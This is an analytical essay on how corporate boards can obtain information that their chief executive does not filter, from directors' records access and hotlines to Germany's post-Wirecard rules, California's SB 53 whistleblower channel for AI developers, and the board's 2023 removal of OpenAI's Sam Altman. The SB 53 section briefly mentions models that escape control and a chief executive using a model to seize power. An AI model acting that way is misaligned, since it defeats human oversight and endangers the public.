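Sharpe proposes giving directors sources of information that the chief executive does not filter. They would have year-round electronic access to sales reports, customer complaints, budgets, strategy documents and performance reviews of middle managers. Business units produce these records in the course of their work, so nobody has written them to persuade the board. The latest figure she had, from 2007, was that only 10% of directors could get company information through an online portal. Directors already have a right to such records under section 220(d), but they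 have to ask the company for them, a step Sharpe's proposal would remove.

Sharpe also suggests an ombudsperson to whom employees can bring concerns, much like the one Dallas proposed. Companies often have this person report to the chief executive, but Sharpe would have them report to the board. Boeing's settlement included an ombudsperson programme for employees who do safety work on the regulator's behalf. Sharpe thinks employees might trust an ombudsperson as a fellow insider, or might suspect a spy for senior management and prefer to talk to a director. Directors could also be allowed to speak freely to staff and customers and visit the company's sites. German law already gives some directors a right to question department heads.

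Chief executives would resist giving directors access to employees and facilities outside the boardroom. In a 2001 survey of 132 chiefs that Sharpe cites, almost half of the North Americans disagreed that directors should have this access, and another quarter were unsure. Sharpe accepts that directors could undermine a chief, and suggests that they tell the chief about their meetings with staff afterwards. She answers the objection that directors have no time by arguing that small amounts of information through the year are easier to absorb than a large pack just before a meeting. She wants regulators to make companies disclose which channels they have instead of imposing one design, but concedes that this could become a box-ticking exercise.

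Direct access might have worked at Wells Fargo, where a director who could search the personnel records could have found the yearly totals of dismissals without Tolstedt's slides. But Sharpe assumes that most chiefs are honest and that their main fault is tunnel vision. Telling the chief about each conversation afterwards would show a dangerous chief which employees to punish, so that part of her plan does not give the board an independent channel. A chief could also learn from access logs which records a director had opened, unless the board controlled the logs. Searching databases helps only directors who know what to look for, whereas an ombudsperson can raise matters the board had never thought to ask about. For a board worried about its chief's intentions, the ombudsperson is therefore the most valuable part of the proposal, provided that the board, not the chief, decides the person's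 pay and tenure.

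## Directors' direct access to employees below the chief executive

Directors can hear from employees without appointing an ombudsperson. They can meet staff privately, sit in on management meetings, receive hotline reports or, in Germany, serve alongside directors elected by the workforce. These routes differ in who picks the employee and how soon the chief executive learns about the conversation. This matters little when a director asks about the budget, but an engineer with something damaging to say about the chief executive will probably say nothing if they expect the chief executive to find out.

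### Private sessions and the stock exchange's access rule

At companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, directors who are not executives must meet regularly without management, and the audit committee must periodically meet separately with the internal auditors (NYSE, 2003). Companies with a controlling shareholder can skip some of the exchange's other standards, such as having a majority of independent directors, but not these. The current manual keeps the same framework (NYSE, 2026).

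The chief executive always knows about these sessions because they are on the calendar. The exchange's commentary treats regular scheduling as an advantage because nobody can then take a session as a sign of trouble. Regular scheduling also protects the people directors meet, since a head of internal audit who sees the committee alone every quarter can make a complaint without attracting extra attention. The exchange requires these sessions with auditors, but it doesn't require any committee to meet the head of compliance, the general counsel or a head of safety without the chief executive.

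The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to publish governance guidelines that address "director access to management and, as necessary and appropriate, independent advisors". It sets no minimum standard, so a company could comply by letting directors call any manager at any time or by making them ask the chief executive first. Many companies promise full access but ask directors to arrange meetings through the chief executive or the corporate secretary, or to copy the chief executive on written messages. A director who follows these instructions tells the chief executive about every conversation. Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft list their shares, does not require such guidelines. Delaware's section 220(d) entitles directors to a company's records but does not mention conversations with its staff.

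A director can still visit an office and talk to people two or more levels below the chief, in what managers call a skip-level meeting. If the chief's office chooses whom the director meets, the chief is still selecting the board's information. If the director picks names from a staff list, the chief can find out afterwards from calendars or the employees' managers, but has less chance to prepare anyone. Random selection also protects employees who report problems by making them harder to identify. If a director meets 20 randomly chosen members of the safety teams each quarter and one describes an order to skip a test, a chief who wants to punish the source has 20 suspects. But if only three people knew about the order, the chief can narrow the suspects to those three.

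### Control functions that answer to a committee

Heads of control functions are better protected if a board committee decides their pay and dismissal. Companies commonly compromise by having the head of internal audit report to the audit committee about the work and to an executive about budgets and administration.

In 2002, Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit at WorldCom, an American telephone company. She reported to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, but could also go to the board's audit committee. Her memoir, *Extraordinary Circumstances* (2008), describes how her team found that the company was recording ordinary running costs as investments, which inflated its profits. The team did some of the work at night so that colleagues would not notice. Sullivan asked her to postpone the audit until later in the year. Cooper went to Max Bobbitt, the committee's chair, and in June 2002 the company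 announced that it had misstated its accounts by about $3.8 billion.

Cooper's direct access to the committee worked even though she reported to the executive she was investigating. But she had ledger entries that any accountant could check, and the company's new outside auditor agreed with her. A safety engineer who believes the chief executive intends to ignore a limit will rarely have evidence that strong.

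### Directors at management meetings

*Netflix Approach to Governance* (Larcker and Tayan, 2018) describes how Netflix let directors watch its executives at work. One director attended the monthly meeting of the top seven executives. One or two attended a quarterly meeting of the top 90, and two to four attended a two-day quarterly review for the top 500 employees. Directors were expected to observe without taking part, because Reed Hastings, then the chief executive, did not want their presence to change the meetings. They could ask questions afterwards and tell the other directors what they had learned.

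Netflix also replaced the usual slides with a memo of 20 to 40 pages, which went to directors and the top 90 executives. The memo linked to the analysis behind it, and directors could open any document on the company's shared internal systems. They typed questions into the memo, and managers answered before the meeting. Directors spent four to six hours preparing, and board meetings took only three or four hours.

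These practices make it harder for a chief executive to select and frame the information the board receives. A director who has watched executives argue about a plan will notice if the board's papers leave out the losing argument. One Netflix director valued seeing how management had handled topics that later came to the board. But everyone in the room knows a director is there, and some will behave differently whatever the chief wants. A chief with something to hide can also discuss it at another meeting.

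The evidence comes from interviews in early 2018 with Hastings, some senior executives and seven outside directors, with no comparison to similar companies. The directors were overwhelmingly positive. One said that without such openness there would have been more second-guessing, and the board would have been much slower to invest in programmes. That confidence is useful when the chief executive is honest, but a dangerous one would benefit from it just as much. Openness also does not prevent mistakes. In 2011 Netflix announced that it would move its DVD business into a separate company called Qwikster. Its shares fell 19% on the announcement and by as much as 70% over the following year.

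Larcker and Tayan leave open whether the approach would work elsewhere, and ask what qualities a chief executive would need to agree to it. Hastings gave directors this access and could presumably have withdrawn it. Directors cannot infer much from a chief executive's refusal, because honest chief executives also have reasons to refuse. *Should Directors Attend Management Meetings?* (2018) reports the common worry that directors will stray into running the company.

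### Germany after Wirecard

Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees it. German lawyers had long disagreed about whether supervisory directors could question staff without going through the management board. Wirecard, a payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. According to JD Supra's *Global Accountants Liability Update*, that scandal led to the first draft of a reform. The reform took effect in July 2021, with transitional periods for some parts.

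In Germany, section 107(4) of the Stock Corporation Act now lets any member of the audit committee, acting through the chair, get information directly from the heads of the central departments responsible for the committee's subjects. Oppenhoff (2021), a law firm, places these heads at the first level below the management board. The chair must pass the answer to every member of the committee, but the management board must be told of the inquiry without delay (*unverzüglich*). An early version of the law gave only the chair a right to question department heads, according to Morgan Lewis' *Germany's New Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act* (2021).

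The wording gives the committee a little discretion over what it tells management and when. Noerr's *New Supervisory Board Rules in Act Strengthening Financial Market Integrity (FISG)* (2021) interprets the duty as telling management about the process of obtaining the information. On that reading, the committee must tell management that it asked, but not necessarily what it learned. German civil law defines *unverzüglich* as without culpable delay, so the committee cannot wait until its next meeting to notify management. But the wording does not plainly require notice beforehand, so a chair could probably ask first and notify management straight afterwards.

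The chief executive therefore cannot block the question or edit the answer, but soon knows which department head gave it, and the management board has a large say in that person's career. *Leitfaden für Prüfungsausschüsse* (2023), a German guide for audit committees, lists talks with department heads as one way for a committee to judge whether management's accounting is cautious or aggressive. Management learns little from a notice if the committee talks to every department head each year, but a great deal if the committee has never used the right before.

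The right might not have exposed Wirecard. Prosecutors later charged its chief executive and its head of accounting, one of the people the committee would have asked. The right also depends on the committee's chair. A research note for the Bundestag, the German parliament, considers a supervisory board chair who receives a tip about the chief executive's misconduct and refuses, without consulting the other members, to follow it up. The note starts from the principle that supervising the chief executive is a task for the supervisory board. A committee member whose chair is stalling would therefore have to take the matter to the supervisory board.

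### Directors elected by the workforce

German employees also have colleagues on the supervisory board. Under the *Aktiengesetz (AktG)*, as reproduced by Omnilex, shareholders appoint the board's members except where separate laws let employees elect some of them. Employees generally fill a third of the seats at companies with more than 500 staff in Germany and half at those with more than 2,000. At the larger companies, the chair has a casting vote, and the shareholders' side can choose the chair if the two sides can't agree on one.

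An employee can talk to one of these directors at lunch without the chief executive knowing. The chief executive cannot choose these directors or remove them from the board, and the law forbids the company to penalise them for doing the job. In principle, this is closer to an independent channel than what American directors normally have.

Volkswagen's experience is less encouraging. Half of its supervisory board represented employees, yet it was American regulators who exposed the software that Volkswagen had used for years to cheat diesel emissions tests. In 2007 a German court convicted Peter Hartz, its former head of personnel, over secret bonuses of almost €2 million to Klaus Volkert, who led the company's works council and sat on the supervisory board. Management can therefore try to buy a worker director's goodwill, much as in Tirole's model of the supervisor who hides proof. Worker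 directors also have their own interests, above all jobs, and might not report a plan that protected jobs but endangered the public.

### What hotlines catch

Employees do find out about serious wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, more than any other group, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed after speaking up.

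Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. These suits are most common in health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds in one study, compared with 14% in other industries. The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it cannot show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet. It also concerns reports made outside the company, which often follow an internal complaint that the company ignored.

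An anonymous hotline is meant to catch problems early. American securities rules require a listed company's audit committee to set up a way for employees to submit concerns confidentially and anonymously, but only about accounting and auditing. Many companies accept other complaints too, though the rule doesn't require the committee to read one about safety. Compliance staff, who generally work for the chief executive, usually receive the reports first and decide which ones the directors see.

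Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed reports collected by a firm that runs hotlines for many companies and found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and paid smaller fines. In a 2018 Harvard Business Review article, they reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years. These are correlations, and well-run companies may have both trusting employees and fewer legal problems. Still, directors should hesitate to treat few hotline reports as good news. Wells Fargo's directors could not tell whether the fall in hotline complaints that Tolstedt reported meant less misconduct or less trust in the hotline.

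Wells Fargo's employees may have had reason to distrust the bank's internal reporting channels. In 2017 the US Labor Department ordered the bank to reinstate a manager and pay him about $5.4 million, finding that it had dismissed him after he reported suspected fraud to his superiors and the bank's hotline. The bank disputed the finding.

For *Paper versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) made test inquiries to the hotlines of nearly 250 companies and found that about a fifth had an obstacle that would have hindered a real report, such as a disconnected telephone line. An audit committee could run a similar test by submitting an invented complaint about an executive and checking how long it takes to reach the committee, and in what form.

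### A director who was not persuaded

Theranos, a California start-up, claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Its board included George Shultz, a former American secretary of state, whose grandson Tyler joined the company in 2013. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the company, describes what followed in *Bad Blood* (2018).

Tyler Shultz came to believe that Theranos was discarding inconvenient data and overstating the accuracy of its tests. In 2014 he raised his concerns with Elizabeth Holmes, the founder and chief executive, and got a contemptuous reply from her deputy, Sunny Balwani. He resigned, and Holmes telephoned his grandfather George Shultz, a Theranos director, to complain about him. Tyler then explained the problems to his grandfather over dinner with Erika Cheung, another employee who had worked in the laboratory. Holmes had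 told George Shultz that the company's devices were already in use in medical helicopters and operating theatres. Tyler and Cheung knew how poorly the devices worked even inside the company, but George Shultz believed Holmes.

Cheung later wrote to federal regulators, who inspected the laboratory and found serious deficiencies. Tyler Shultz became a source for Carreyrou. When Theranos suspected him, its lawyers confronted him at his grandfather's house. His parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. In 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

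Few employees will have better access to a director than Tyler Shultz had to his grandfather, who sat on the Theranos board. The two were close, and Tyler had seen the evidence himself and brought a second witness. But his grandfather had no scientific training and still had to choose between their word and that of the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes. He apparently relied on what Holmes told him about the devices, which was no check on her. He could have tested her claims better by having samples of the same patients' blood sent to both Theranos and a hospital laboratory and comparing the results.

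Even if George Shultz had believed his grandson, he could not have dismissed Holmes. According to Carreyrou, she held more than 99% of the votes, and Shultz later testified that the board never voted on anything because she would decide anyway. He could have resigned in protest or gone to a regulator.

### California's reporting channel for AI companies

California's *SB 53*, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to bring employees' reports to their directors. These are AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only one such company from public information, OpenAI. The number has probably grown since.

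These companies must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model theft that causes harm. To make a report, the employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the transparency rules in the same law. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

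Directors may therefore wait up to three months to learn of a report, and the chief executive normally receives it too. If the employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share the report "shall not apply" to that person, but the exception does not forbid anyone to tell them. Other officers still receive the report, and some of them may owe the chief executive their jobs. An employee who wants to report a danger has to accuse the chief executive of wrongdoing to have any chance of keeping the report from them.

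The Institute for Law & AI finds other weaknesses, including that the law does not make clear who counts as a covered employee. The term could mean anyone working on information security or only a handful of people on a safety team. A smaller group makes it easier to guess who made a report, and the law does not explicitly stop companies from trying to find out. It also does not define a "reasonable" reporting process, so an executive who might be the subject of a report could run it. Contractors, who do much of the outside testing of AI systems, have no protection. The California Assembly analysis lists their removal among the changes to the bill.

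Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. Once they show that the report contributed to their treatment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without it, according to the text published by FindLaw. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) says retaliation can include demotion, cuts in pay or hours, harassment and reassignment to an undesirable job. But this protection requires "reasonable cause" for the employee's belief, while the anonymous process requires only good faith. An employee with an honest but poorly supported suspicion may use the process and still have no claim under this law if the company identifies them and retaliates. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with a maximum of $1 million for breaches of the law's transparency rules.

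The protection for catastrophic-risk reports covers disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not name directors, though a court might well decide that a director has authority over every employee. An engineer who calls an independent director is relying on that interpretation for protection.

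The law is also poorly suited to a dangerous chief executive. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, a cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large it is. A chief executive who used a model to seize power would usually be directing it. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also objects that the law leaves out risks from lawful federal activity.

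An employee could more easily report a chief executive who overrides a safety limit. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, so breaking a limit in that framework breaks the law. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, including staff who are not covered employees, who reports the breach to the government or to someone with authority over them. It does not protect employees who report the breach of a limit that exists only in an internal policy or a promise to the board.

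An employee who distrusts the internal process can go to the attorney general instead. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that the attorney general's office will have to understand and test claims about AI systems and has announced plans to hire an AI expert. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed. The summary will not include complaints that stay inside companies.

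Europe has since extended protection to more people than California does. In November 2025 the European Commission opened a channel for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act directly to its AI Office. From August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive also covers breaches of the act, and it protects contractors and relatives who face retaliation. The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel but, unlike California's law, does not require them to pass reports to the board. California's quarterly deadline is unusual because it gives directors a date by which to expect an update, so they know to ask if a quarter passes without a report or a statement that there were none.

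### Objections to going around the chief

Chief executives can reasonably object to direct access. Staff who lose an argument with the chief may reopen it with a director, and managers may treat a director's passing remark as an instruction. The chief remains responsible for results but loses some of the authority needed to produce them. If most chiefs are honest, most companies that allow direct contact will have these problems without gaining any protection from a dangerous chief. Netflix's rule that directors watch and do not intervene reduces them, as does Hastings' warning that directors should not try to influence decisions outside the boardroom. Directors can also tell the chief that they will meet staff every quarter without saying who will attend. This is less courteous than reporting back after each meeting, as Sharpe suggests, but it does not give the chief the names of the staff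 involved.

Boards value direct contact with executives partly because it lets them judge possible successors, which also gives those executives a reason to make the chief executive look bad. The executives who approached OpenAI's directors about its chief executive in 2023 were senior people who had their own disagreements with him. A rival may still be right, and often knows more than anyone else. Directors should rely more on a rival's documents than on the rival's opinions, and should seek confirmation from someone who would not gain from a change of chief executive. If three members of one faction have compared notes, directors should treat their complaints more like one report than three independent ones.

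Retaliation is harder to deal with, because directors who step in to protect a particular employee reveal to the chief executive that the employee spoke to them. The board could instead protect a whole group in advance by requiring a committee of directors to approve before the company dismisses, demotes or transfers anyone on its safety teams, whether or not they have ever met a director. The rule would not reveal who had spoken to directors, and any attempt to remove someone would go to the directors that person might have spoken to. But it would slow ordinary staffing decisions and protect some people who should be dismissed.

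Direct access to employees doesn't help if the chief has filled the company with loyal people. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2015) found that fraud was more likely, and detection less likely, where the chief had appointed more of the top executives and directors. *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues, 2013) found that companies were less profitable and did worse after large acquisitions when a smaller share of their top executives had joined before the chief took office. Both findings are associations, but they suggest that directors should talk to people who were there before the chief. A company still run by its founder has no such people. Former employees are a partial substitute, particularly those who left the safety teams.

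A chief's influence over hiring also weakens further down the company. The chief may choose ten senior executives carefully and never meet the engineer who maintains the access controls on an unreleased model. That engineer is less likely to be personally loyal to the chief or to know what the chief intends. But someone has to carry out any instruction to grant unusual access or switch off a check, so directors who ask junior staff about odd instructions may learn of one before anyone senior is willing to explain it.

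## What OpenAI's directors were told before they fired Sam Altman

The board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. Three of the board's six members were insiders: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The board governed a non-profit whose mission was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, so the directors did not answer to shareholders. But the three independent directors could not outvote the three insiders, so they needed an insider's vote. Sutskever supplied it, along with most of the written case against Altman.

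Much of the sworn evidence about these events comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused Altman, Brockman and the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that, after a three-week trial, the jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims. The jury did not rule on the merits, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his board. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

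The witnesses had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley left the board when Altman returned. Sutskever and Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, now run competing AI companies, as does Musk. Sutskever also had a financial reason to protect OpenAI. He told the court that his stake in it was worth about $7 billion, according to the broadcaster CNA, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

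### Six claims about Altman's candour

The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour, and their case consists of many small episodes. The table lists the main ones and who alleges them. GPT-4 was OpenAI's most capable model at the time, and GPT-4 Turbo was a later version.

| Claim | Who makes it | Under oath? |
|---|---|---|
| The board learned from social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT | Toner | Yes |
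| Directors did not know that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Toner, in a podcast interview; unnamed directors, through press accounts | No |
| Altman said that three additions to GPT-4 had passed a safety review, when only one had | Toner, through press accounts | No |
| Microsoft released GPT-4 in India before the safety review, and Altman did not tell the board | Toner on the early release; press accounts on India and Altman's silence | Only on the early release |
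| Altman wrongly said that GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review | Toner on what he told the board; Murati on what he told her | Yes |
| Altman lied to other directors to get Toner off the board | Toner | No |

Nobody seems to deny that the board heard about ChatGPT late. Toner said so in a podcast interview, which Hetzner (2024) covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She repeated it in a video deposition that Musk's lawyers played to the jury, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Altman's defenders dispute whether it mattered. An anonymous post on X pointed out that programmers could already use the model underneath ChatGPT. Marcus, a prominent critic of OpenAI, replied in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the consumer product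 was the one that went viral and that the board should have known it was coming. The company presented the launch as a research preview, so Altman may have thought it too minor for the board. But the directors of a non-profit set up to develop AI safely had more reason to expect notice of a new product than a retailer's directors would.

The $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund invested in other young AI companies. Directors were surprised to learn that Altman owned it himself, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Toner said in her podcast interview that he had not told the board. Because he owned the fund, OpenAI's investors would not share in the fund's profits. Altman said that he did not benefit from it, and OpenAI ended his ownership in 2024. In 2023 he had told a Senate hearing, in testimony that Marcus quotes, "I have no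 equity in OpenAI." That could be literally true, because the fund was not a stake in OpenAI, but it could still leave a listener thinking that he had no financial ties to the company's business.

Altman did disclose at least one conflict of interest. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified about a proposal that OpenAI buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. Both men told the board about their interest and did not vote, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. Zilis disliked the deal, which she called "super out of left field", because Helion had not shown that it could produce energy at scale.

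### The safety reviews

Three of the claims concern the Deployment Safety Board, a committee that OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had set up to review potentially risky models before release. It was separate from the board of directors. Few directors could test a model themselves, so its approval was one of the few signs of safety they could follow from outside. A false report about the committee would therefore have done more harm than a missed product announcement.

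In the winter of 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. According to the same account, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board. Toner testified that Microsoft had released a version without approval, though the reports of her testimony do not mention India. The claim about the enhancements is the more serious charge against Altman because he would have told directors about approvals the committee had not given, whereas he might not have known at first about Microsoft's failure to get approval. It is also easier to check, since the committee should have a record of what it approved.

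GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, is the best-documented case. Toner testified that OpenAI released it without a review and that Altman told the board it did not need one. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not have to go to the committee. She then asked Jason Kwon, the general counsel at the time, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

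Murati easily checked Altman's account by asking Kwon, the general counsel whose advice Altman had cited. Any director could have done the same, and Delaware lawyers would probably have seen nothing odd in it. But the mismatch between the two accounts could have had several causes. Altman may have lied or presented a casual remark as a ruling, or Kwon may have given the two of them different answers. *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk* (Ratnam, 2026) describes the mismatch as a discrepancy that caused confusion about whether the model needed a review. Murati, who heard both men, thought Altman's version was untrue.

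David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert, testified that if Altman had released the model without a review and falsely said that none was necessary, a non-profit's board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). His reasoning is sound, since a review is of no use to a board that learns it was skipped only when something goes wrong. But it depends on the assumption about what Altman did, which Schizer had no role in testing.

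### Toner's place on the board

In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff. Altman asked to speak to her, and she testified that he was worried about the paper because the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI. In her podcast interview she said that he then "started lying to other board members" to push her out. Press accounts from late 2023, citing unnamed people, said, for example, that Altman had told colleagues McCauley wanted Toner to go, which McCauley denied.

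Sutskever's evidence makes Altman's wish to remove her look less sinister. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, he said that he had discussed her departure with Altman and had supported it at least once. He thought that publishing the article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman a few weeks later, had therefore shared his complaint. A chief executive may openly argue that a director should leave, but Altman allegedly misreported one director's opinion to another, which would have let him influence what directors knew about each other. They could defend themselves against this by comparing notes, and once they did, the attempt gave them more reason to distrust him.

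### Why no single episode was enough

Toner said in 2024 that the board took no action for years because Altman could always give an "innocuous-sounding explanation" when it raised a concern. Each explanation may have been reasonable. She testified that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" and had "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries among OpenAI's senior leaders.

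Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated Altman for the New Yorker and spoke to more than a hundred people close to him. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said they had found no smoking gun, only many small episodes that added up.

Six doubtful episodes are strong evidence if each needs its own unlikely innocent explanation, but much weaker if one explanation covers them all. OpenAI was growing very fast, its safety procedures were new, and Toner said that the Deployment Safety Board became "less slapdash" while she was a director. In a disorganised company, a disorganised chief executive might forget to mention a launch, misremember what a committee had approved and misstate a lawyer's advice. But disorganisation would not explain why Altman lied to colleagues about a director, if he did. It would also lead him to describe some safety reviews as less favourable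 than they were, and nobody has described him doing so.

### How the directors got past Altman

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. In his deposition he said he had not acted because removing Altman was not feasible until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors, including Zilis, then left in quick succession during 2023, and the smaller board made the removal possible.

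In Adams and Ferreira's model, a friendly board learns more because the chief executive tells it more. But a board's friendliness with the chief can also discourage other people from speaking candidly to it. One director on OpenAI's earlier board, a co-founder, had serious doubts about Altman. He had talked to Murati about removing Altman "for a long time", CNA reports, but he held back from the board while he thought that most of its members were friendly with Altman.

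According to Toner, the decision to fire Altman began when Sutskever contacted her with his concerns. He had not often spoken with her or McCauley that year. Murati also told directors about her doubts. The independent directors talked to Sutskever and then asked him for evidence, starting with whether he had screenshots. He thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request.

Sutskever wrote a memo accusing Altman, on its first page, of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. He testified that the memo was 52 pages long, but The New Yorker reported about seventy pages. He also wrote a memo critical of Brockman, which might explain the difference, though he did not say so in his testimony. CNA reported from the trial that he gathered evidence for about a year, but in his deposition he said only that he had considered removing Altman for that long.

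Ilya Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. When Elon Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he had not sent it to Altman, Sutskever said Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions "disappear". For a few weeks the directors had a detailed account of their chief executive that he could not edit and did not know about, which most boards lack.

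### One main source

The memo was much less independent of Murati than its length and its author suggested. Sutskever testified that "most or all" of its screenshots came from her. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, took him through it item by item. Her questions showed how much of the rest came from Murati as well:

- The section on GPT-4 Turbo and Kwon's advice used only Murati's screenshots. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the committee had reviewed the model, or whether Altman had wanted it to.
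- The memo said that Y Combinator, a start-up investment firm that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this, and she was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not check with Lightcap.
- Murati was the source for the claim that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. Sutskever did not ask Brockman.
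- The private texts between Altman and Brockman came from Murati, Sutskever believed. So did her own critical review of Altman.
- A section accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" against Murati for giving him feedback. It mentioned that another employee, Diane Yoon, had been in meetings between them, but Sutskever had not asked Yoon what happened.

Sutskever had some evidence of his own. He said that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. When asked why he had not contacted the people he named, he said that it had not occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati. By the time of his deposition, he had come to see second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

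The directors therefore heard Murati's complaint twice, once from her and once through Sutskever. In the invented example of the engineer who complains to both a director and the ethics office, the second report does not make the complaint any more likely to be true. Sutskever's endorsement did add a little, because he knew both people well and his own experience fitted what Murati told him. But he had already wanted Altman gone for a year, which made him a weak check on her claims. Those claims could all be true, and she later repeated some of them under penalty of perjury, but the directors had only one source for most of them.

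The directors also had knowledge that did not come from her, because they could compare what Altman had told them with what they later found out. Toner's complaints about ChatGPT and the GPT-4 enhancements are examples. A long memo from an insider probably persuaded them so quickly because it described behaviour they thought they had seen for themselves.

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, had also compiled notes critical of Altman, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). The notes would be a partly separate source, although Amodei runs a competitor. Sutskever thought Amodei had made unfair demands, including to run all of OpenAI's research and that Brockman leave, and blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them.

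The memo named people the directors could speak to, including Bob McGrew, Nick Ryder and Peter Welinder. As far as Sutskever knew, no director spoke to Welinder. He did not know whether anyone had followed up on McGrew and Ryder. The directors had reason to be cautious, since Altman might have heard about any of these conversations, but some checks would have carried little risk. They could have asked the Deployment Safety Board for its list of approvals, as part of a general review of safety procedures, and compared it with what Altman had told them. They could also have talked to former employees, though some had a reason to stay silent.

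OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, under terms that threatened them with the loss of equity they had already earned. Hetzner reports that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave up his equity so that he would not be bound. Altman said in May 2024 that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity back and that he had not known about the clause, adding, "I should have". Former employees who signed risked losing equity if they criticised the company to outsiders, and they could reasonably have wondered whether a director counted as an outsider.

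### After the firing

The board told Altman he was fired on a video call on the Friday and published a short statement saying that he had not been "consistently candid", without giving examples. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal, and he told the court that he avoided the internet for most of that weekend.

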